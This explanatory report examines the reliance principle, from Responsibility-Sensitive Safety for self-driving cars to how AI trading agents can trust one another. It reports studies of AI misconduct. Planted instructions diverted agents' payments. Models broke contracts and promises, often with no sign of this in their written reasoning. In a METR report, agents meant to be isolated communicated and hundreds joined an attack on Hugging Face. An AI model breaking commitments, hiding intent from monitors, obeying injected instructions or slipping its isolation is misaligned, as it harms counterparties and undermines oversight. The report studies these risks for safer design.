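A self-driving car works out the limit that each of its neighbours in traffic places on its movements, then keeps to the strictest. This works only if the limits never conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking lorry in front would have to accelerate and brake at once. The rules avoid this conflict by making the follower alone responsible for the gap. The responsibility reading of the principle therefore has a mathematical advantage as well as a moral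 one.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), extends its proof to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. It concludes that no collisions can occur if all road users respond properly, a result it calls "utopia". *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems, and its guarantee also requires all agents to comply.

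### When another car breaks the assumption

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops after 20 metres rather than 25, and the proof no longer guarantees the follower's safety. If the follower keeps braking at just 4 m/s², it hits the car ahead at about 23 km/h. Under RSS, the car ahead is responsible because it exceeded its braking limit.

Under the fifth rule, once another car has failed to respond properly, the follower must look for a way to avoid a collision, using the simple prediction that the other car will keep doing what it is doing. Here the follower needs to brake only slightly harder, at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which grades test scenarios by the braking they demand, would class this as high-risk but feasible, since it treats a scenario as infeasible only above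 7.06 m/s². The follower may also swerve, as long as it still responds properly to everyone else. Mobileye adds that it may cross lane lines to do so.

The same rule works fairly well for *Koenig v. Coe*. With the illustrative values above, a car doing 50 miles an hour needs about 83 metres to stop. Clarence Coe saw the Buick 200 to 250 feet (61 to 76 metres) away, and it was not slowing down. Even if Coe had priority, the fifth rule would have required him to stay at his stop sign.

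The formulas also give the BGH's result for the man running across the bridge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest example values for pedestrians of half a second for response time and 2 m/s² for acceleration and braking. With these values, a man running at 12 km/h needs 6.6 metres to stop. The centre line was about 6.25 metres from the kerb, so nobody could count on him to stop there. A man walking at 5 km/h needs 2.4 metres and could easily have stopped.

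In RSS, a warning sign is usually a physical fact, either that the other road user can no longer stop in time or that he is not braking when he should. Such signs are precise and easy to program, but courts also recognise earlier ones, such as a pedestrian plainly not paying attention. A pedestrian looking at his phone may not stop, even though he is still physically able to stop in 2.4 metres.

### Children, hidden cars and other exceptions

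An RSS car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, so the car may "drive at a normal speed". If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If he steps out later, the car is not responsible. RSS allows different parameters for pedestrians and for different roads, but its example does not make the exception for a six-year-old that German, Austrian and Californian law all make.

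The fourth rule, on limited visibility, has a similar gap. An RSS car must allow for road users it cannot see, except those whose behaviour would be unreasonable, so it may assume that no child will dart out from behind a parked car. Austria's Supreme Court similarly allowed drivers to assume that no child would leap out of a hedge, unless something specific suggested that children were nearby.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose a way to build in such specific signs. The car would start with a prior probability that a child will run out, and adjust its permitted speed as that probability changed. A ball rolling into the street would bring the car down to a very low speed, because a child often follows. In their example, the prior is low in the middle of the night. German law is stricter on that point, at least past a sign warning of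 children, where a driver must in principle allow for them at any hour.

When violations are frequent, engineers face the old dispute about speeding again. If a building hides the main road, an RSS car may assume that nobody is approaching faster than some maximum speed, which an engineer has to choose. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, three drivers in ten do 70, and the car needs six seconds to turn across the road without making anyone brake. It needs a clear view of 83 metres if it assumes 50, and 117 metres if it assumes 70. In choosing the speed, the engineer also chooses between the responsibility reading, which gives 50, and the foreseeability reading, which gives 70.

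RSS has no rule that a car that breaks the rules loses the right to rely on others. A car's own speed is part of the formula, so a car that drives too fast has to keep a larger gap. This resembles the view that violations should count only if they contribute to the harm. RSS has no equivalent of supervision, because cars on the road don't select or instruct each other.

RSS lets a car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front of it. This assumption is bolder than it looks, because on a motorway the following car often cannot see that third vehicle. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment, the follower may find itself facing a stationary vehicle. Without the assumption, a follower travelling at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 45 metres to be safe, even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and many drivers leave less. The RSS paper acknowledges that if the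 assumption fails, the crash may have no clearly responsible party, since the driver who came too close has swerved away unharmed.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators, not manufacturers alone, to set these values, because they determine what every driver, robotic or human, may assume about the others. They would allow different values for robots and people, and for dry, wet and icy roads. A higher *B* makes the model true of more drivers but requires larger gaps.

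Regulators have set very few of these values. IEEE (2022), an engineering association, found only two precedents when it presented its own standard. Germany's rules for automated vehicles let a car assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which in the example above means a gap of 48 metres. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking by the lane-keeping system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

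IEEE 2846-2022 lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider in each of a set of driving scenarios. When one car follows another, the only assumption listed is how hard the vehicle in front might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include speed, response time and how fast the pedestrian can change direction. Some scenarios include people who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore it. But the standard gives the limits as symbols, without numbers, so two developers can follow it and still build cars that keep different distances.

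IEEE defines a reasonably foreseeable behaviour as one that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This is the foreseeability reading with a low threshold for what counts as foreseeable. Speeding easily meets it, and with enough data almost any violation has a measurable rate.

IEEE (2025) has since published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check the results. It has also approved an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, to the original standard, which its working group on behavioral safety lists as pending publication. The group warns that neither the standard nor the amendment guarantees the safety of the whole system, and neither covers errors in what the car perceives.

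One way to find the numbers is to measure what people do. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They searched the video for four of the scenarios and took the most extreme value in each as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

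Nobody should put that figure into the formula, because with *B* at 2.01, the required gap in the example is zero. The gap is meant for emergencies, and the video shows only how people brake on a quiet campus when nothing goes wrong. Certad and colleagues also warn that some of their samples are too small, including one with only three pedestrians. The same caution applies to a purchasing agent that has seen 328 honest invoices.

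### Repairs and objections

The zero also exposes a flaw in the formula, which Koopman and colleagues found. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded their work and employed one of them. The formula checks only where the two cars stop, so it can approve a gap at which a follower with better brakes would hit the car ahead while both are still moving. Their extended formula also requires a positive gap at the moment when the two speeds are equal. For the campus figure it gives 2.2 metres instead of zero, which fixes the flaw but is still an absurdly small gap at 72 km/h.

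Their larger criticism is that a car rarely has the values it needs. Friction, slopes, curves, worn tyres and wet brakes all affect stopping distance, and two cars on the same snowy road can have very different grip. For two cars at 25 m/s, their calculations give a gap of about 40 metres on a good surface. If the follower is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip, the gap is 727 metres, which would be unacceptable as a standard gap in good conditions.

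They reply by dividing the conditions into small categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately in each. The car then has to recognise which category it is in. They admit that uncertainty remains, but it is now confined to whether the car has chosen the right category, which engineers can at least test.

Others find RSS too cautious even with good data. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, calls for rules that account for turn signals and local driving cultures. It also describes an extension that lets a car count on swerving as well as braking, so it can keep a shorter distance. Engineers continue to build on the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that hand some driving functions to outside services.

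### What careful driving now requires

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the robotaxi company Waymo, examines whose expectations a car should meet, which RSS takes for granted. It distinguishes empirical expectations, about what people will do, from normative ones, about what they ought to do, and defines good driving mainly by the normative ones. This distinction is close to the one between the foreseeability and responsibility readings, but the paper applies it more to how a car should itself behave than to what it may assume about others.

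Software that predicts other road users combines assumptions about how they should behave with evidence of how they do behave. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, such software assumes normal, law-abiding behaviour but checks for anomalies that suggest rule-breaking. A model trained on recordings of real traffic learns that nearly everyone stops at red lights and predicts that they will. If three in ten drivers speed on a particular road, it would presumably learn that too, even if no one had decided whether it should take speeding into account.

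The British government's draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. One of the ten principles is that a vehicle should predict hazards and respond to them proactively. On its face, this requires more than RSS, which often does not respond until another road user has done something wrong, and is closer to what the House of Lords expected of the bus driver in *Upson*. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

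According to UN News (2026), a draft UN regulation similarly requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's, and requires manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

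The standard of a careful driver is less precise than it sounds. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe other researchers' test of two mathematical models of a careful driver, both of which appear in the UN's lane-keeping regulation. Compared with real drivers facing a possible crash, one model generally responded later and the other earlier.

A self-driving car can also be too cautious. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons that should guide a car's decisions, including avoiding caution that disrupts traffic. The draft UN regulation has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to guidance reported by GlobalAutoRegs, ordinary interaction, such as slowing for traffic lights, does not breach it. One respondent to the British government feared that people would drive more aggressively around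 very cautious vehicles, and pedestrians may also exploit them. A regulator who raises *B* as a precaution therefore may not make the road safer.

### Contracts between components

Software engineers call the general form of promises like those in RSS an assume-guarantee contract. It consists of an assumption *A* about everything outside a component and a guarantee *G* about the component's own behaviour. The component fulfils the contract if it satisfies *G* in every environment that satisfies *A*. For the car in the example, *A* includes that no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², and *G* is that it never hits a car ahead from behind. Two components fit together if each one's guarantee covers what the other assumes.

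This looks circular, since each component's guarantee holds only if the other's does. The circularity is harmless for guarantees *not* to do something, provided each component keeps its guarantee for as long as the other has kept its own, and for one moment longer. Then neither can be the first to fail, so neither fails. The proof for RSS has this structure.

When agents promise to *do* something, this circularity can prevent them from ever acting. If the supplier's agent guarantees to ship once it has received payment, and the purchasing agent guarantees to pay once it has received the brackets, both can honour their contracts forever without trading anything. RSS avoids this problem only because it guarantees no more than the absence of collisions, which would also hold if every car stayed parked. To start a sale, one agent has to guarantee a first step unconditionally, or both have to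 use a third party.

A contract also does not specify what happens when its assumption is false. Suppose the purchasing agent guarantees to pay within a day of delivery, on the assumption that the supplier's account is the one on file. If the supplier's agent sends a new account number, the guarantee lapses and the contract lets the purchasing agent do anything, including pay a thief. Its engineers have to write a second contract for that case, which might require the agent to hold the payment and alert a person. The fifth rule of RSS serves this purpose for cars, as does the duty to react to warning signs in law.

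### What a software agent lacks

An engineer can write such contracts for trading and coding agents, but will struggle to fill in the assumptions. In RSS, the limit on braking is credible because tyres have limited grip. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles cannot brake at more than about 1 *g*, or 9.8 m/s². Even a driver who wants the car behind to crash is under the same limit, so the follower can plan for the hardest braking without knowing the driver's intentions. But physics does not stop a driver from steering into the next lane, so there RSS also depends on people behaving properly.

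Nothing comparable limits a trading or coding agent. The supplier's agent can double its price, change the account number or sell the same brackets to forty customers within a second. An agent that writes software can delete a database about as quickly as it can rename a file. An engineer could still write down a maximum for such behaviour, but would have to base it on the provider's word or on past conduct, and the 2.01 m/s² from Aachen shows that past conduct may reveal little about the worst case.

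Cars also approach each other over seconds and in plain view, so the follower can measure the gap throughout, whereas a forged invoice looks the same as a genuine one until the money has gone. A car in trouble can usually brake, but software has no general equivalent. If the purchasing agent holds a payment, it may put the company in breach of contract, and if a coding agent stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave both copies unusable.

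Engineers can build artificial limits. If the bank refuses to transfer more than 500 euros a day for the purchasing agent, a thief can steal at most 500 euros a day through that agent, whatever the supplier's agent says. Such limits are the closest thing software has to friction, and they work for things that somebody can count and block, such as money, messages and access to files. But they can't ensure that a statement is true, such as the supplier's agent's claim that rejected brackets are sound. The purchasing agent can assume the claim is true only if it has some reason to believe the supplier's agent.

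## What gives an agent grounds to expect compliance from another AI agent

A purchasing agent that meets an unfamiliar sales agent cannot count on all the grounds that people have for expecting strangers to obey the law. A driver who crosses on green has good grounds to expect a stranger to wait at the red light. The police can identify him by his number plate, and a court can punish him. He has also spent his life among people who stop at red lights, and he is enough like her that she can predict him by asking what she would do herself.

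Software can use any name, or many names at once, and it is not obvious what an identity should attach to. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest attaching it to the agent instance, meaning the model together with its memory, tools and history for a particular user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, so knowing the model is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

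Punishment also does not deter AI agents as it does people, since fines and prison have no effect on software. *Governing AI Agents* doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act too fast for anyone to follow.

Training is a partial equivalent of socialisation for AI agents. Developers train language models on human writing, then train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) notes that a model with this second kind of training will often refuse a malicious request, but that a user with the right hardware can run a model that never had it. The purchasing agent cannot tell from a few messages whether the agent it is dealing with runs on a model that had this training.

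Two copies of one model are more alike than any two people, but models from different developers may differ even in what they treat as a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that some models in repeated games treated an announced plan as binding, while others treated it as mere talk.

### A company behind the name

Identity is the easiest of these grounds to restore. Chan and colleagues describe identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a company's, and linking it to an agent or the agent's actions. They compare it to registering a car. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone needs it, for instance to sue.

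Suppose the purchasing agent confirms that the supplier's agent acts for a registered company. It then knows whom to sue if the brackets never arrive, and the company has a reason to keep its software working properly. Riedl and Desai add that under agency law, the law on acting for someone else, outsiders should know who the principal is so they can decide whether to do business with that person.

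Verifying who is acting doesn't show that they will act lawfully. Fraudsters can have valid passports, and anyone can register a company. If a supplier is a week old and has no assets, a buyer who has verified its name can sue it but won't recover any money.

An agent can also carry its own ID, like a product's serial number. The ID would distinguish one instance from another, and could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that started them. An internet address does this badly, because it may change and several users may share it. But thieves can steal IDs, and leaked records of an agent's activities would help attackers pick out valuable targets.

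It may still be possible to identify an unregistered agent's owner afterwards. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then having the agent's vendor search its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect when owners were not trying to hide, and a version that survives paraphrasing still worked when they were. The method needs a vendor with records to search, so it presumably wouldn't work for an agent running on its owner's own computer. It also identifies the owner too late to help a buyer decide whether to pay.

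### Permission to act

A verified company may still deny that its agent had permission to sell anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons to deal with this. In the parts order, it would work as follows.

1. A manager at the supplier logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users to other websites. The provider issues a signed digital file, called a token, that identifies her.
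2. She registers the sales agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, containing a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The sales agent presents the tokens. The purchasing agent checks that the signatures are genuine and that the permission is still valid.

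If every check succeeds, the buyer has good evidence that a particular person authorised this agent to sell brackets for, say, up to 5,000 euros until Friday. Without such proof, an American buyer might have to invoke "apparent authority", the doctrine that a principal must answer for acts a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised. South and colleagues are unsure how courts will adapt the doctrine to AI agents, and a signed token reduces the need for it.

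The token does not prove that the agent will stay within its permission or that the company is honest. A supplier that plans to ship nothing can still sign a valid token. The token also would not have exposed the thief who planted a bank account number in an easily fooled sales agent, because the agent did have permission to sell. The manager could guard against this by signing the account number as well, so that no message to the agent could change it.

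South and colleagues reason similarly about permissions in general. They think natural language instructions are too ambiguous, and too easy for an attacker to override, to be the only safeguard. They propose having a language model translate instructions into machine-readable rules about which files, accounts and services the agent can use. A person would approve the rules and ordinary software would enforce them, much as a bank's software enforces a daily transfer limit.

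Tokens can also list what an agent cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent processes only text and cannot watch a specialist's video assessment, but the medical portal is designed for users who can see everything. The agent adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, and the physician overlooks it. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

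Skipping the checks can have legal consequences. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, the parties to a deal can agree on a security procedure. If one party ignores the procedure and so misses an error that following it would have caught, the other may be able to avoid the effect of that error. A buyer that never checks the token may therefore be unable to hold the supplier to a mistaken order.

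Delegation gets harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose the sales agent hires a logistics agent, which hires a courier's booking agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains that common login systems are designed for a person who consents on the spot and for a single handover of authority. It found no production-ready standard that lets everyone in such a chain trace the authority back to the person who first gave it. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still at an early stage.

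Companies already let their agents deal with other agents. A2A, a protocol that Google launched for communication between agents, had more than 150 adopting organisations in 2026, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), and PayPal was among those using it in real transactions. An agent can prove whom it works for more easily than others can detect its misbehaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the most agreement on using identity credentials to attribute actions, while methods for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature.

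### Certificates

A certificate is meant to provide evidence about an agent's behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest it could cover which tools the agent can use, how much it does without human approval, how it treats confidential information and how capable it is. They think weaker agents could be easier for stronger ones to manipulate, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

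A certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and some properties may be impossible to test, such as whether an agent will ever break a particular rule. Users can also modify their agents after certification, so the certificate may no longer be accurate. De Snaijer's proposal to let surgeons rely on certified robots avoids much of this difficulty because a surgical robot has a much narrower task than a sales agent, which can say almost anything to anyone.

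The certifier may not have checked anything. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. This is adverse selection. A dubious website has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, the wrong sites will apply for it.

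A buyer sometimes doesn't need to know whether an agent is reliable, because the buyer can check the work. If a coding agent delivers a program, the buyer can test it. This works less well for brackets, since loading a bracket until it breaks destroys it.

### Track records

A fraudster cannot simply fabricate a record of past conduct, but the record must be long to prove much. The purchasing agent can skip escrow on the 500-euro order only if the risk of cheating is below 0.4%. Suppose a supplier has delivered 328 orders in a row. A supplier that cheats on a random 0.4% of orders would still have about a 27% chance of such a run, because 0.996³²⁸ is about 0.27. The agent would need to see about 750 honest deliveries in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

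Even 750 deliveries prove little about the next one if it differs from them. The supplier may have replaced its agent's model overnight. A fraudster can deliver hundreds of cheap orders and then cheat on an expensive one, or invent the customers who report the deliveries. Conduct also depends heavily on the situation. In the games in *When Agents Lie*, the same model ranged from perfect honesty in some games to near-total deviation in others. A record of delivering small orders of brackets is therefore much weaker evidence about a large order on credit than about another small order of brackets.

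AI agents seem able to use a peer's record to judge its reliability. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models a history of past interactions with four peers and tested how often they could identify the most reliable one, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. On one set of exam questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, leading models scored above 85%, while two small models scored between 40% and 52.5%. Reliability here meant giving correct answers, and a peer that builds a good record to exploit it later is a harder problem.

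### Money at stake

A supplier can also expose itself to punishment in advance by leaving a deposit with a third party, which gives it to the buyer if it can prove that the supplier cheated. Suppose cheating on the order would gain the supplier 500 euros, and the third party can prove cheating in 80% of the cases where it occurs. The deposit must then be more than 500/0.8, or 625 euros, to make cheating unprofitable.

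One deposit cannot protect every buyer. If the supplier's agent sells the same brackets to forty buyers within a second, it gains 20,000 euros, and losing a 625-euro deposit will not deter it. The purchasing agent must therefore find out how many other orders the deposit backs, or insist on one reserved for its own order.

With a deposit, the buyer doesn't need to judge the supplier's character and can be compensated even when the cause is a software fault. But a deposit deters only someone who stands to lose it, and a thief who has taken control of the sales agent would lose the supplier's money rather than their own. A deposit sized to the price of some brackets also won't cover the injuries if one breaks above a customer's head. Insurance could cover larger losses, and Chan and colleagues mention it as one way to give companies confidence in agents, but a flat premium would weaken the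 supplier's incentive to take care.

### How agents treat each other in experiments

All this evidence is useful only if the relying agent weighs it sensibly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market to see how AI agents buy from one another. Assistant agents ordered restaurant meals or building work for up to 100 invented customers from service agents representing up to 300 invented businesses. The assistants searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

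In one experiment, some businesses tried to mislead the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and text posing as instructions to them. The stronger models mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually immune. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to mislead, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a seller that doesn't know which model a buyer uses can't tell how easily somebody else might mislead that buyer.

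Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, also accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. It matters for reliance because an agent that takes the first offer will miss the many warning signs that are visible only by comparison, such as a price that is half what everyone else charges.

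Other experiments found the opposite fault. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The scenarios specify all the probabilities and costs, so the best decision can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

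Those six often paid for checks that were not worth the price. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Gemini 3.8 Flash tested anyway in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have improved the decision, whatever the result. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet all six bought it. Agents look too suspicious here, although they looked too trusting in the first-offer evidence. Both can be true because an agent can spend money on pointless checks and still fail to make an obvious comparison. Weighing a risk is also much easier when someone supplies the probability, which no one will do for the purchasing agent.

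Evidence on whether models keep agreements is less encouraging. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes with a cooperative partner. They still broke it for extra profit when it was easy to fulfil. Telling them not to break it, or describing institutions that gave them an incentive to comply, reduced the range to 2.8% to 13.1%.

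The lower figures are the better guide to a market with courts and contracts, but at 2.8% the expected loss on a 500-euro order would be 14 euros, seven times the cost of escrow. The agents that behaved better also earned significantly less, so a supplier that cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instruction out. These results may not predict behaviour in real trade, because a breach in a game harms nobody and a model may detect that it is in a game.

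Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in six short games without a written contract, where every player announces a move and then chooses one. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. That figure overstates the danger, because it includes departures that left everyone better off or hurt only the model itself. More worrying for a counterpart, most of the models usually broke their promises without any sign in their written reasoning that they knew they were doing so. Monitoring that reasoning for plans to break a promise would therefore miss many broken promises.

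An agent may also break a promise because it could never have kept it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their setup does not allow, such as reporting back tomorrow when nothing will restart them after the conversation ends. The counterpart is let down whether the agent cheats or is unable to deliver. A deposit or a threat to sue can discourage cheating, but guarding against inability requires asking beforehand what the agent can do.

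Agents can mishandle promises in group conversations too. Normally only the person who received a promise can release the other side from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right person had released them. If the supplier's agent has promised to hold some brackets for the purchasing agent, and a rival buyer tells it that they are no longer needed, it might sell them to the rival in good faith. Giving the models the correct rule stopped them from deferring to the wrong people, and an agent can also keep its own record of what it has promised to whom.

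### When counterparts fail together

The purchasing agent might try to make up for unreliable counterparts by consulting several. If five agents each fail 1% of the time, independently, all five fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are five copies of one model and every failure comes from a flaw they share, they all fail together once in a hundred cases, so consulting all five is no more reliable than consulting one.

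Even a rare shared flaw makes it much more likely that several agents will fail together. Suppose five agents each fail in one case out of a hundred, and one in a hundred of those failures comes from a flaw they share. All five then fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a million times as often as if their failures were fully independent. Five confirmations of a bank account therefore provide little more evidence than one if the agents are built on the same model or all read the same forged email.

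Shared flaws also change a company's risk across many orders. If thefts are independent, the company's expected loss on 10,000 orders of 500 euros each is about 5,000 euros. If all the suppliers instead use the same sales agent, there might be a 0.1% chance that thieves will exploit a flaw in it on all 10,000 orders. The expected loss is still 5,000 euros, but the company now has a 0.1% chance of losing 5 million. The threshold for using escrow is based only on expected losses, so it doesn't distinguish between the two situations, even though the second could bankrupt the company.

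METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one research model, and the attackers coordinated, so their defections were closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones.

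Using different models helps, but models from different developers may still share weaknesses because they learned from much of the same text. A different source of information is better. For example, if a purchasing agent doubts an account number, calling the supplier's office is a more reliable check than asking another agent.

### Which dealings could run on reliance

The driver with the green light doesn't need to check the other driver's number plate or licence, because the law requires everyone to have both, and in many countries insurance too. No comparable system yet covers trading agents, so the purchasing agent cannot presume that an unknown counterpart has a verified owner. But it can check in a second or two, so the argument that checking would bring trade to a standstill gives it little excuse not to.

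What the buyer may assume after that depends on the reading of the principle. On the responsibility reading, a verified company and a valid delegation are the buyer's main grounds for expecting compliance. The company owes the brackets, and the buyer may leave the company to control its own software. On the foreseeability reading, the buyer must also consider how such software behaves. Lord du Parcq expected people to guard against negligence that experience had shown to be common, and a buyer who has read that agents break contracts in a tenth of test runs would have trouble calling a breach unforeseeable. However, such results are better evidence about an agent's unsupported promises than about a company's deliveries, since the company can lose a lawsuit.

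No court has decided what evidence would be enough. The reasons behind the principle suggest something like the following.

| Kind of dealing | Evidence that would justify relying by default | What the agent should still check |
|---|---|---|
| Small order, with a loss the company can absorb | Verified company and valid delegation | That the account matches the one the supplier signed |
| Work that is cheap to test, such as a program | None about the agent itself | The work |
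| Large payment that nobody can reverse | Verified company, valid delegation, and a deposit or escrow that covers this order | The payee, through a separate channel |
| Claims the buyer cannot easily test and that could lead to injury | Test results from an independent body, and a company able to pay for the harm | That the results belong to this batch |
| Any deal with an agent whose owner nobody can trace | None of the usual kinds | Everything that matters, before paying |

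A long record of similar orders can justify dropping escrow for the next one, but it should not move an order into a less demanding row. For orders in the first row, the company should also cap the total money outstanding with agents built on any one model, which it can do only if the agents' tokens or certificates identify the model. Ten thousand small orders may each be safe enough to pay for immediately, but if most of the suppliers use the same sales agent, the company is in effect placing one very large order with a single counterpart.

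## What defence is allowed, and how others respond to it

A purchasing agent may still have doubts about a supplier after checking its identity and permissions, and must then choose a defensive measure. Some measures burden only the company that takes them, while others hurt the supplier, who may be innocent. The table lists measures from mild to severe.

| Measure | In the parts order | Main legal limit |
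|---|---|---|
| Checking | Looking up the supplier in the company register | The agent may use only information it has a right to see |
| Keeping a margin | Ordering 50 brackets before ordering 5,000 | Almost none |
| Escrow | Paying a third party until the brackets arrive | The buyer cannot impose it after promising to pay in advance |
| Refusing to deal | Buying elsewhere | Existing contracts, and discrimination and competition law |
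| Reporting | Telling the police or warning other buyers | Liability for false accusations |
| Retaliating | Withholding money from a supplier that has cheated | Only what the contract or the law allows |
| Striking first | Disabling the supplier's agent before it can cheat | Nearly always unlawful |

Refusing to deal can do more harm when software does it. A supplier barely notices one lost customer, but if thousands of purchasing agents share a blacklist, one mistaken entry can shut an honest firm out of its market within an hour. Competition law treats buyers who agree on a boycott more strictly than a buyer who decides alone. It is unclear whether agents have agreed to a boycott if they merely run on the same model and reach the same decision.

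A report should also include only what the agent knows. In the earlier example, 98 in 100 suppliers who asked for payment into another firm's account were honest, so an agent that reported each of them for fraud would nearly always be wrong. It can safely report that a supplier made the request.

### Self-defence, hacking back and broken contracts

The law allows force in self-defence only under narrow conditions. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code covers a defence that is necessary to avert a present, unlawful attack. The attack must be under way or about to begin, so suspecting a later attack is not enough, and the defender must choose the mildest means that would reliably stop it. Self-defence in English and American law similarly depends on an imminent threat and a reasonable response.

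German lawyers generally confine self-defence to attacks by people. If a man sets his dog on someone, the dog is his weapon and the victim may defend himself under section 32. If the dog attacks unprompted, section 228 of the Civil Code applies, which forbids damage out of proportion to the danger. By analogy, section 32 would cover defence against software that its deployer sends out to steal, and section 228 would cover defence against software that goes wrong by itself. The analogy is loose because lawmakers wrote section 228 for physical things.

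Neither rule gives a company much freedom to hack back. It can block an attacker on its own systems without special justification, but breaking into the attacker's systems is generally a crime. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes no exception for victims. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited exception, but neither passed. A good reason for the ban is that attackers often work through other people's computers. If a thief has tricked the supplier's sales agent into giving out a false bank account number, a purchasing agent that breaks into the supplier's systems to stop the fraud harms the supplier, which is also a victim.

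Expecting the other side to breach a contract does not normally excuse breaching it first either. If the company has promised to pay in advance and stops the payment on a mere suspicion, it is in breach. In American sales law, section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows a party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other side will perform to send a written demand for assurance and, if commercially reasonable, suspend its own performance while it waits. If the other side does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which is 30 days at most, it has repudiated the contract. An agent could easily follow this procedure when an account number changes.

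After an actual breach, section 2-717 lets the buyer deduct its damages from the price still due, but only under the same contract and after giving notice. An agent that received 40 brackets instead of 50 may not make up the loss by underpaying for screws it bought last month under a separate contract.

### Three games

A lawful measure can still be unwise, because the counterpart may react to it. Game theory studies cases where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose.

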